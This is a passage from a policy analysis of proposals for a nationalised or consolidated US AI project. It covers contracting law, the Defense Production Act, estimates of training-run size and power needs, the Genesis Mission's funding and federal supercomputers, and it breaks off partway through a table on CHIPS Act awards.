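The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, a law in which Congress permits spending for a stated purpose. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from signing contracts for more than Congress has provided. The Pentagon can move several billion dollars a year between its accounts, within limits that Congress sets, and in principle that might be enough to start a project of Hammond's size. Aschenbrenner's version would need a new appropriation on the scale of the pandemic laws. Congress's ordinary annual spending bills, including defence, total less than $2 trillion.

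The rules for multiyear contracts are another problem, because they suit ships and aircraft better than AI, where the best chips and training methods may change within a year. Agencies can already sign such contracts, usually for up to five years. For most large equipment purchases, the Pentagon has to show that the design is stable and that a longer contract will save money, and Congress must approve the biggest contracts individually. If Congress later withholds the funds, the agency has to cancel and usually pays the contractor a fee.

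Private labs do not face the government's limits on contract length. Anthropic has contracts that run for many years and pays far more for compute it buys at short notice. A government project limited to short contracts could pay those higher prices all the time. The "broad" authority the Commission recommends would probably need a new law, and it may be the most useful part of the recommendation.

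An ordinary contract wouldn't give the government ownership of a model. Under standard defence terms, a contractor usually keeps ownership of the software it develops. The government gets wide rights to use software that it paid for in full, narrower rights if the company shared the cost, and an ordinary licence for a commercial product. It isn't clear how these rules apply to model weights. A lab would probably start from a model and methods that it had developed with private money, so officials would have to negotiate for control at the outset. Congress could make control of the weights a condition of the funding.

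### The Defense Production Act

The DX rating comes from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The Act lets the president require companies to accept orders that are necessary for national defence and to fill them first. It defines national defence broadly, including energy and critical infrastructure. DX orders take priority over the more common DO orders, and both take priority over ordinary orders. A company that receives a rated order passes the rating on to its own suppliers.

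The secretary of defense can already approve a DX rating, so this part of the Commission's plan would need no new law. The customer still pays the normal price, so a rating saves time but not money. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reports that waits for large gas turbines had reached six years and that manufacturers had sold out through 2027. A rated project could move to the front of that queue.

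Giving some orders for AI chips a priority rating would make other buyers wait, mostly other labs and cloud companies. Officials would in effect be choosing which companies could grow. If they rated every order in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem", the labs would be back on equal terms, but buyers in other industries would have to wait.

A priority rating under the Defense Production Act could bind Nvidia, but not the factories in Taiwan that make most advanced AI chips. The Act exempts employment contracts, so the government couldn't use it to make researchers work on the project. It is less certain whether officials could order a lab to train a particular model. In 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Act. But its regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and a lab could argue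 that this includes a model built to the Pentagon's specification.

Another part of the Act lets the president finance production through loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments, or by paying for equipment in private factories. He normally has to find that the product is essential to national defence and that industry can't or won't supply it in time without help. That finding would be hard to make for frontier training in general while private companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. The case would be stronger for something the market doesn't supply, such as a data centre with no Chinese parts. Congress has to provide the money in either case, and it has never given this programme enough at one time to build a gigawatt of AI capacity.

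The Act also allows competitors to make cooperative agreements under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust law. The labs could use such an agreement to write shared safety rules, as Hammond proposed, but joining would be voluntary, and he wanted to compel them. The government can also use the Act to demand information. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Act to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimated amount used to train GPT-4. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers are temporary, so a project that depended on them would need Congress to keep renewing them.

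The Act doesn't let the president merge the labs or take them over. President Truman tried to seize the country's steel mills in 1952, during a labour dispute in the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't without authority from Congress. A law that nationalised a lab would have to compensate its shareholders. Hammond's proposed ban on the riskiest private training runs would almost certainly need a new law too.

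### Who pays, who owns and who has to join

| Proposal | Who pays | Who owns the models | Do the labs merge? | Is joining voluntary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hammond | Government, several billion dollars | Government owns those it trains for its own use; the rest is unclear | No, but they share a venture for the riskiest work | No |
| Aschenbrenner | Congress, trillions of dollars | Unclear | Yes | In name |
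| USCC, 2024 | Congress, no sum given | Unclear | Not mentioned | Probably for labs, but not for suppliers with rated orders |
| Harris and Harris | Government backing | Depends on the choice between contracts and nationalisation | Depends on the same choice | Depends on the same choice |

The biggest gap in these proposals is who would own the models, which would largely decide whether labs joined willingly. A contract that let labs sell their models would attract them, but taxpayers would then be helping to pay for a commercial product. If the government kept the models for itself, it would have to compensate the labs for lost revenue or force them to take part. Hammond's proposal avoids some of this conflict because the runs he most wants have no commercial value, so a lab would lose little by giving up the resulting models.

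Although the government can require a chipmaker to deliver its usual product sooner, it can't easily require researchers to have good ideas, and they can resign. For that reason, Aschenbrenner's nominally voluntary merger may be more realistic than an openly forced one, provided the staff believe in the project.

### Aschenbrenner's dates

Aschenbrenner expected AI to bring in more than $100 billion a year for large technology companies by 2025 or 2026. He predicted that officials would start asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027, and that the project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

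The essay's revenue forecast looks about right. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $108 billion a year, excluding Google and Microsoft. The idea of a Manhattan Project for AI came up earlier than the essay predicted, as the Commission recommended one only five months after the essay appeared.

Dubach checked the forecasts against events up to May 2026 and found good support for most of those about technology and infrastructure, but little for the political ones. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no president had used the Defense Production Act for such a project. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, was described in the language of the Manhattan Project but did not combine the labs. The government had also loosened its controls on chip exports. In December 2025 President Trump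 said Nvidia could sell more advanced chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue.

Dubach counts the growth of defence contracting as a partial success for Aschenbrenner, citing a $200 million Pentagon contract with Anthropic. That seems generous, because the contract is worth about 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and buying a company's services is very different from directing its research.

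By December 2026 the leading labs were still competitors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would give outside investors a claim on any merger terms. Aschenbrenner's prediction could still come true, because he allowed until 2028 and expected the government to move suddenly. He thought Congress would have to be involved partly because the project would need trillions of dollars, but private investors and lenders have so far been willing to supply money on that scale. If that continues, a government that steps in will probably do so for control or security and have less need to pay for the training.

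## How large a training run a consolidated US project could afford

In July 2025 Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that a US state project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's run and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest known at the time. They estimated that this would be about two years ahead of the existing trend. Their analysis considered what the supply of chips and power would allow if politics and money were no obstacle, and did not recommend or predict such a project.

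One estimate is based on a budget and another on the chips that American companies were likely to own anyway. Comparing the two helps separate what new public money would buy from what the government could get by pooling the companies' chips.

### From a budget to a training run

The budget estimate starts with $244 billion a year for three years, which is NASA's peak share of GDP in the Apollo years applied to the US economy of 2025. The whole calculation fits on one line:

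0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

| Step | Result so far |
| --- | --- |
| Set aside 20% of the budget for costs other than hardware | $195 billion a year for hardware |
| Multiply by 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar | 4.3 × 10²¹ operations per second from the first year's chips |
| Add two more years of purchases, with 30% more computing power per dollar each year | 1.7 × 10²² operations per second |
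| Run all the chips for 100 days | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Assume 40% utilisation | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Double the speed by using lower-precision arithmetic | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that it achieves in practice. The final doubling is needed because the price data are for 16-bit numbers, and chips can process about twice as many 8-bit numbers per second. The assumed price is equivalent to about $45,000 per H100. Epoch AI lists the chip alone at about $25,000, so the higher figure presumably includes the server and network.

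The timing in the formula is optimistic because every chip, including those bought in the third year, works from the first day of the run. A 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to start in September, but three years of spending from July 2025 would last until mid-2028. Without the third year's chips, the result drops to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

### Pooling the chips that companies already buy

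For the other estimate, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's revenue and multiplied it by the US share of the world's AI compute. This gave hardware spending of about $230 billion a year and a stock of chips with the combined computing power of 27 million H100s. They calculated that a project with all these chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

That last number is hard to reproduce. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so 27 million of them at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. The correction barely changes the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, but it brings the two estimates closer together.

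The $230 billion is a forecast of private spending, so this estimate includes no new public money. It is at least as high as the budget estimate because American companies were already on course to spend about as much on AI hardware as an Apollo-sized programme would. Most of the project's advantage must therefore come from putting the chips under one organisation.

By Berg and Ho's figures, being two years ahead of a trend of fourfold annual growth means a run about sixteen times larger than the trend would give. They estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five, which is about a year of growth. The remaining gain, roughly three- or fourfold, has to come from extra chips or from devoting more of the pooled chips to a single run.

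Devoting all of the project's chips to one run would be very unusual. OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its R&D compute on final runs in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of the company's total compute in 2025 went to serving customers. Every company whose chips the project used would have to stop serving customers and running experiments for 100 days.

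### The power supply

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents at a single site would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. They started from a server with eight H100s that draws 10,200 watts, added 10% for cooling and other overheads, and assumed that chips would become 40% more energy-efficient each year. They then multiplied by 40%, the same utilisation rate they had used to calculate the size of the training run. Without that last step, the result is 18.5 gigawatts.

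The step is probably a mistake, because utilisation measures arithmetic, not electricity use. A chip that achieves 40% of its peak arithmetic spends the rest of its time fetching numbers from memory, sending results to other chips or waiting for them, and its memory, network links and cooling need power throughout. The site also needs enough capacity for the moments when all the chips are calculating at once. Average consumption would be somewhat below 18.5 gigawatts, since chips don't always run at their rated maximum, but it should be much closer to that than to 7.4.

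Data from existing sites also suggest that 18.5 gigawatts is more realistic than 7.4. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, or 1,400 watts for each 700-watt H100. Berg and Ho's server and cooling figures also give 1,400 watts per H100 before they apply the 40%. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent, with a mix of older and newer chips. The 7.4-gigawatt figure implies only 274 watts per H100-equivalent, whereas 18.5 gigawatts implies 685, which looks achievable for a stock made up mostly of 2026 and 2027 chips.

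Both figures are far beyond any single data centre of 2026. Epoch AI puts the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at about 1.1 gigawatts and 700,000 H100-equivalents. A project on one site would need seven times that much power by Berg and Ho's figure and seventeen times by the corrected one. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, to become the largest in July 2026, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It expects Meta's Hyperion to be the largest by January 2028, with 3.7 million. At 40% utilisation, Hyperion could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, roughly an eighth of Berg and Ho's headline estimate.

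The correction also weakens Berg and Ho's argument that power wouldn't be a serious bottleneck. The 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants they cited as due in 2027 would cover their original estimate of 7.4 gigawatts, but less than half of the corrected 18.5. They also suggested expanding the sites already planned at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, which they said would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 gigawatts, those shares rise to about 10% and 29%. The cost of generating equipment would rise from their estimate of $8 billion to about $20 billion, which is still small, but the project would still face the long queue for gas turbines.

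A government could avoid much of this problem by leaving the chips where they are. Berg and Ho considered a single site because it was the worst case for power. Chips in existing data centres already have electricity, so a run spread across many sites would need much less new generation. However, the sites would have to keep exchanging parameter updates over a long-distance network. Waiting for those updates lowers utilisation, and if utilisation fell to 20%, the run would be half as large.

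### The same estimate with 2026 figures

US GDP reached an annual rate of $33.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026). The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would now be worth $132 billion a year, and Apollo's would be worth $264 billion.

Private spending has grown much faster. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion for 2026, or about 2.2% of US GDP. Some of that money goes abroad or pays for things like warehouses. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) counts only private AI investment inside the United States and still finds about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter, which equals Apollo's peak. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent over 50% more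 in the third quarter than in the first, so the narrower measure has probably passed Apollo's peak too.

The stock of chips has also exceeded the 2025 forecast. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so buyers added about 13 million that year. Epoch AI finds that additions are growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, buyers would add about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to more than 50 million by December, with perhaps 42 million of them installed.

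About three-quarters of the computing power covered by Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* was in the United States. If that share holds for all AI chips, the country will have about 30 million working H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, more than Berg and Ho expected the project to gather by the end of 2027.

Chip prices are harder to estimate. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent including the building. Dividing the industry's spending of nearly $1 trillion in 2026 by the 33 million H100-equivalents it is adding gives only about $30,000. The table uses both prices, with the same 30% yearly improvement, 100-day run and 40% utilisation as before.

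| | Berg and Ho, July 2025 | With 2026 figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo-sized budget | $244 billion a year | $264 billion a year |
| Cost per H100-equivalent in the first year, all included | $56,000 | $30,000–50,000 |
| Run from three years of new money | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.4–2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| US chips available for pooling | 27 million by the end of 2027 | about 30 million by the end of 2026 |
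| Run from pooled chips | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP (1.8 × 10²⁹ at 40% utilisation) | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

A government that pooled every American AI chip could therefore start a run of Berg and Ho's headline size about a year earlier than they expected, without buying any hardware. A project that used new money to buy chips, starting in 2027, would not have them all until the end of 2029. By then the largest private run would reach about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP anyway, if the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI studied earlier continued.

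### How much a project would still add

An extra $264 billion would add about 36% to what the four companies are spending in 2026. The computing power of new chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, so this would equal about four months of growth, or less if the public money replaced some private money.

Concentrating the money on one machine would matter more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the hardware for the largest private training run will cost $200 billion by 2030, with a plausible range of $30 billion to $1 trillion. Three years of an Apollo-sized budget would provide about $630 billion for hardware. That is about three times the central projection, though private spending at the high end of the range would exceed it.

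Pooling existing chips would add more computing power than new money would. At the end of 2025 the United States had roughly 12 million working H100-equivalents, assuming the same three-quarters share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, probably the lab with the most compute, was using 1.74 million, and the largest single data centre had about 470,000. A run on all the American chips could have been about 25 times larger than one at the largest data centre. OpenAI could have achieved almost a fourfold increase alone if it had stopped all other work and spread one run over all its sites. The remaining sevenfold increase would have required chips that others owned or used. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so that sevenfold increase equals a little over a year of growth.

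Merging the labs would not give the government all of that compute. The five largest labs had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them, 3.5 times OpenAI's share. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, including many of the chips the labs rent, so the government would have to deal mainly with the cloud companies.

The benefit of pooling should also shrink as the leading labs take a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and expand their compute a third faster than the world does. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. In that scenario, a government that waited five years would find that companies outside its control had already done most of the consolidation.

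Pooling existing chips would cost less than building new ones, but renting 30 million H100-equivalents for 100 days would still cost about $110–220 billion at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the range used earlier for GPT-4.5. This is less than one year of an Apollo-sized budget. However, no buyer could rent every chip in the country at the market price, and this estimate excludes the losses of everyone who depended on them. If the project took half the chips and left the rest in service, it could still do a run of 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 200 times the size of Grok 4's, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known.

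### Chip prices, Taiwan and the order of experiments

All the new-money estimates assume that the government could buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips without raising their price. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out any effect on prices. If prices doubled, the budget would buy half as many chips and the run would be half as large.

Supply was already tight in 2026. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald, so even a company with plenty of money couldn't spend it as planned. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025: high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Epoch AI calculates that this memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. The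 Federal Reserve (2026) also describes high-bandwidth memory as an increasingly binding constraint and notes that two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, dominate its production.

Until those suppliers expand, extra public money would mostly let the state outbid private companies for chips. A priority rating under the Defense Production Act would also divert chips to the state, and at a lower price, but it wouldn't bind the memory factories in Korea.

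A war over Taiwan would do more damage. Berg and Ho point out that the kind of crisis most likely to produce a national project could also cut off the supply of Nvidia's chips. New money would then buy very few chips, but those already in American data centres would keep working. Pooling existing chips would therefore be more attractive in wartime, although the stock would shrink as chips failed and nobody could replace them. Government agencies and companies would also want the same chips for intelligence, cyber defence and ordinary business.

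The last objection is that scaling up takes time. Methods that work at one scale can fail at a larger one, so a lab has to do its smaller preparatory runs in sequence, using the results of each to plan the next. Berg and Ho suggest that this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than OpenAI expected.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 400 times the size of Grok 4's. If the project scaled up tenfold at a time, it would need two intermediate runs. At 100 days each, these would take more than six months, about half the time gained by pooling, even if nothing went wrong. The project could save time by shortening the intermediate runs or by taking over labs that had already completed some of them.

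## The Genesis Mission and the computers the US government owns

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a US government AI programme, by executive order on 24 November 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the programme aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

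The Department of Energy leads the programme. The department has 17 national laboratories, some of which began as Manhattan Project sites, and it funds more basic research in the physical sciences than any other federal agency.

### What the government and the companies contribute

The order required the department to build a shared computing platform that connects its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data with AI models. For example, a model might propose a new alloy, a supercomputer would simulate it, and a robotic laboratory would make and test a sample. The results would improve the model's next proposal. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform and 270 days to try to show a first version working on one of them. It published 26 problems in February 2026, according to the University of Washington's *Senate Releases Five More FY7 Appropriations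 Bills*.

The government supplies laboratories, data, research grants and some of the computers. In December 2025 it signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, which mostly offer models, chips and cloud services. The order left the department to write policies later on who owns anything the partners develop together.

In October 2026, 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits for the Genesis Mission. Compute credits let researchers use a company's machines up to a stated value. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The other eight companies, which include Anthropic and Google, promised the remaining $700 million or so. The companies will probably spend less than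 $2.4 billion, since they presumably value the credits at their normal prices.

Through these gifts, private companies are paying for part of a government programme, which is the reverse of a subsidy. But some public money also goes to companies. Wilkinson reports that large research teams needed a private partner to apply for a grant, and that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits among the first winners.

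### Where the $5 billion comes from

The programme had no defined budget when it began. On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that federal agencies would put $5 billion into it. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and would pay for research awards, future grant competitions, datasets and facilities. At the same hearing Kratsios said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

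Little of the $5 billion is likely to be new, because the agencies had to use money Congress had already given them or might give them later. The clearest dedicated funding predates the programme. A budget law of July 2025 gave the department $150 million to organise scientific data and develop AI models for science.

Some reports had suggested that the office of Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the Genesis Mission, was diverting research funds to the programme. Gil denied this to Zhang. If he is right, much of the $5 billion may be for work that the agencies would have funded anyway. If not, the programme is taking money from other research.

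The 278 projects that the department announced in July, selected from more than 5,000 applications, account for only a small part of the $5 billion. Wilkinson puts the value of that grant competition at $293 million, or about 6% of the total, although Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, describes the $5 billion as funding those projects. An equal split of the $293 million would give each team about $1 million, but the actual awards vary a good deal. *US DOE Genesis Mission* (2026), a news agency report, mentions a $60 million investment in AI for nuclear energy.

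The Department of Energy added 18 projects to the Genesis Mission in October, bringing the first-year total to 297 (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Twelve of the 18 were larger, second-phase projects. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) puts the total for the new second-phase awards at $159 million, or about $13 million each.

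### The fight over the 2027 budget

In April 2026 the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee the Genesis Mission. The figures below come from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

| | 2026, enacted | 2027, White House request | 2027, House bill |
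| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Science | $8.25 billion | $7.14 billion | $8.53 billion |
| Supercomputing programme (part of the Office of Science) | $1.12 billion | $1.10 billion | $1.18 billion |
| Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | none | $1.2 billion | none |

Accounts differ on where the $1.2 billion would come from. The House Science Committee says the White House reallocated it from the Office of Science. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) says it would come from unspent money in the 2021 infrastructure law. The second account is more specific and probably describes the formal source. But the White House also requested $1.1 billion less for the Office of Science, so the effect on the department's scientists would be much like a transfer.

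The House Appropriations Committee turned down the new office in May. It doesn't seem to object to the Genesis Mission itself, because it also refused to move $3.5 billion of infrastructure money into power plants. The committee funded two of the six new offices or accounts in the request, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*. In its *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the committee promises more support for computing and AI within the Office of Science, including for Genesis, but gives no sum for the programme. AGU (2026), an association of earth and space scientists, notes that the committee also asked for more detail on Genesis's cost and infrastructure needs.

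The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own energy bill on 12 November, but its announcement gives no figure for the AI office. The two chambers still have to agree on a final version. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, published by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, describes the funding levels as unsettled.

Federal agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that the most likely outcome was another stopgap lasting into February or March. Such laws normally continue the previous year's spending and don't allow new programmes. The AI office had no budget of its own in 2026, so unless Congress makes an exception, the Genesis Mission will have to keep using money from other accounts.

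### Whether any of it trains a frontier model

The Genesis Mission pays for some training. The executive order calls for "scientific foundation models", large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks within a field. These models learn from data such as protein structures or measurements from fusion experiments, and they usually need far less compute than a general-purpose model like Claude. A July 2026 White House report, summarised by the University of Washington, also calls for models specialised by field and more automated laboratories. None of the announced spending is for a frontier training run, and the department instead gets access to frontier models from its partners.

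The grants are also too small for a frontier training run. If a team spent all of a $13 million award on renting H100s at $1.50 to $3 per hour each, leaving nothing for salaries or experiments, it could perform about 1.3–2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly the size of GPT-4's run and at most a twentieth of Grok 4's.

The full $5 billion would pay for more, but it is only about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research spending to spending on final runs, a single $500 million run and the experiments behind it would cost slightly more than $5 billion, leaving nothing for the 297 science projects.

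The Energy Department spends much more than the Genesis commitment on programs that Congress considers essential. It received $20.4 billion for nuclear weapons in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the White House requested $7.1 billion more for 2027, an increase that is itself larger than the Genesis commitment.

### Federal supercomputers and private clusters

In November 2025 the department had the three fastest supercomputers in the world, according to the ranking that the House Science Committee cites. That ranking measures 64-bit arithmetic, which physicists need for precise simulations. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and AI companies rarely enter their machines in the ranking, so a comparison in H100-equivalents gives a very different result.

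| Machine | Who runs or uses it | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier, Tennessee | Energy Department | about 15,000 |
| El Capitan, California | Energy Department | about 44,000 |
| Aurora, Illinois | Energy Department | about 50,000 |
| Solstice, Illinois (announced in 2025) | Energy Department, with Nvidia and Oracle | about 250,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | about 700,000 |
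| Colossus 2, Tennessee | xAI | 1.1 million (forecast for July 2026) |

Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora together have about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI forecast for Colossus 2. The federal figures are rough estimates based on the number of chips and their rated speed at 16-bit arithmetic.

The government used to own a much larger share of AI computing power. Epoch AI's study of AI supercomputers found that companies owned about 40% of the computing power in its data in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell below 20%. Public machines kept getting bigger, but private ones grew faster because companies expected to earn back what they spent.

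The existing federal machines could train a fairly large model. El Capitan could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation, around 15 times as many as GPT-4's training run used and 60% as many as Grok 4's. The software problems can also be overcome. In 2023, researchers at Oak Ridge tested training a trillion-parameter model on part of Frontier and reached about 32% utilisation, although they did not train the model to completion.

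Clearing other users off the machine would be harder. El Capitan's main job is to simulate nuclear weapons, which lets the government maintain them without test explosions. Frontier and Aurora serve scientists who compete for time on them, often a year in advance. An AI lab can give most of its chips to a final training run when it chooses, but the department would have to cancel work it had already promised to support.

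Private companies were to put up much of the capital for the newer machines. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced two computers with AMD at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, as part of a $1 billion partnership in which both sides would share the computing time. It also announced two with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois: Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000.

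At 2026 prices of $30,000–50,000 per H100-equivalent, a machine the size of Solstice would cost about $7.5–12.5 billion. That is roughly seven to eleven years of the department's whole supercomputing budget, so the government could hardly build it alone. A 100-day training run on all of Solstice could reach about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations, over three times as many as Grok 4's training run, but the companies would have to give up their share of the machine for that time.

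Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who left a national laboratory's computing centre for Microsoft, doubts that the state can catch up. In his notes on the government's role in AI, he argues that 50 megawatts sounds like a lot to officials but not to the industry, and that politics influences where the government builds its data centres. He also thinks that paying customers push companies harder than public researchers push the government. An AI company could lose a lot of money if a supercomputer is delayed by months, whereas a year's delay to a federal machine means that some scientists wait longer for their results.

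Lockwood recommends that the government concentrate on scientific computing that needs high precision, on AI for science, and on safety and security. The Genesis Mission mostly fits that advice. But he goes too far when he says that American AI has advanced "despite" government investment. In his own notes, he quotes research that attributes a quarter of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War to government-funded R&D, and public grants supported much of the early academic work on neural networks.

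### Staff and pay

A state project would also need people who have trained frontier models, and nearly all of them work for companies. The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. According to press reports in late 2025, OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, on top of salary.

The national laboratories have more freedom than this comparison suggests. Universities and companies run 16 of the 17 under contract, so most of the staff aren't federal employees and aren't bound by the federal pay scale. But the laboratories can't offer shares, and their budgets depend on Congress. The White House proposed cutting the department's biological and environmental research by 54% for 2027, though the House committee reversed most of the cut. A proposed cut can lead people to look for other jobs even if it never takes effect. Lockwood considers this kind of uncertainty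 "deeply harmful" to keeping talent.

He suggests two ways to cope. One is to plan for constant turnover, with staff who leave for industry after a few years, as many young researchers at the laboratories already do. The other is to offer sabbaticals and joint appointments, so that people can work for the government without giving up a career in industry. He doesn't think shorter hours would attract the people a project needs, because the most motivated ones will work too much anywhere.

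The government has tried something similar with the US Tech Force, a scheme it announced in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at roughly $150,000–200,000 a year. Those salaries may attract good engineers early in their careers, but they would be a large pay cut for a senior researcher at a lab. A state project could avoid the federal pay scale by hiring a lab as its contractor, as Groves hired DuPont, but taxpayers would then have to cover salaries closer to what the labs pay.

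## Chip factory subsidies and the request to extend them to AI

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip factories in the United States and lets them keep the factories. The Act's tax credit is now worth 35% of what a company invests. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to help extend the credit to AI servers, data centres and grid equipment.

Congress passed the CHIPS Act because chip production had moved to Asia. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) puts the US share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity at about 37% in 1990 and 10% in 2022. Shortages during the pandemic had also drawn attention to the country's dependence on imported chips.

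### Grants, loans and a tax credit

Stanford HAI's *What the CHIPS and Science Act Means for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts the Act's total at $280 billion, of which $52 billion was for the chip industry. That $52 billion included $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. The Commerce Department could use up to $6 billion of the factory money for loans and loan guarantees.

The grants came slowly. A company submitted a plan, signed preliminary terms, went through financial checks and then negotiated a final award. The department announced the first final award in September 2024, two years after the Act became law. Companies with final awards received money only after reaching milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or producing a minimum number of chips.

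*Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, explains the dates attached to each project. A company loses nothing if it misses the date when it expected to reach a milestone, but it loses the payment for that milestone if it misses the later due date. If it hasn't finished the whole project by the "clawback date", the department can demand back what it has already paid.

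The tax credit lets any company that builds a qualifying factory for chips or chipmaking equipment claim a fixed share of the cost, without competing for an award. Congress set the share at 25% in 2022 and raised it to 35% in July 2025. According to the trade body SEMI, the credit is refundable, so the Treasury pays cash to a company whose tax bill is smaller than its credit. Construction has to begin by 31 December 2026.

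The tax credit has no fixed budget, so it can cost more than the grants. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) calls it the more important of the two. The *AMIC Multiassociation Letter* (2026), from industry groups, attributes more than $640 billion of investment to it. If half of that investment qualified for a 35% credit, the Treasury would pay $112 billion, nearly three times the budget for factory grants and loans.

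### The largest awards and their conditions

Four companies received about 84% of the grants and loans that the department had awarded by mid-2025. All four have changed their construction schedules.

| Company | Maximum award | Changes to the schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC | $11.6 billion, including loans | Delayed its first two Arizona factories, then moved the second forward from 2028 to 2027 |
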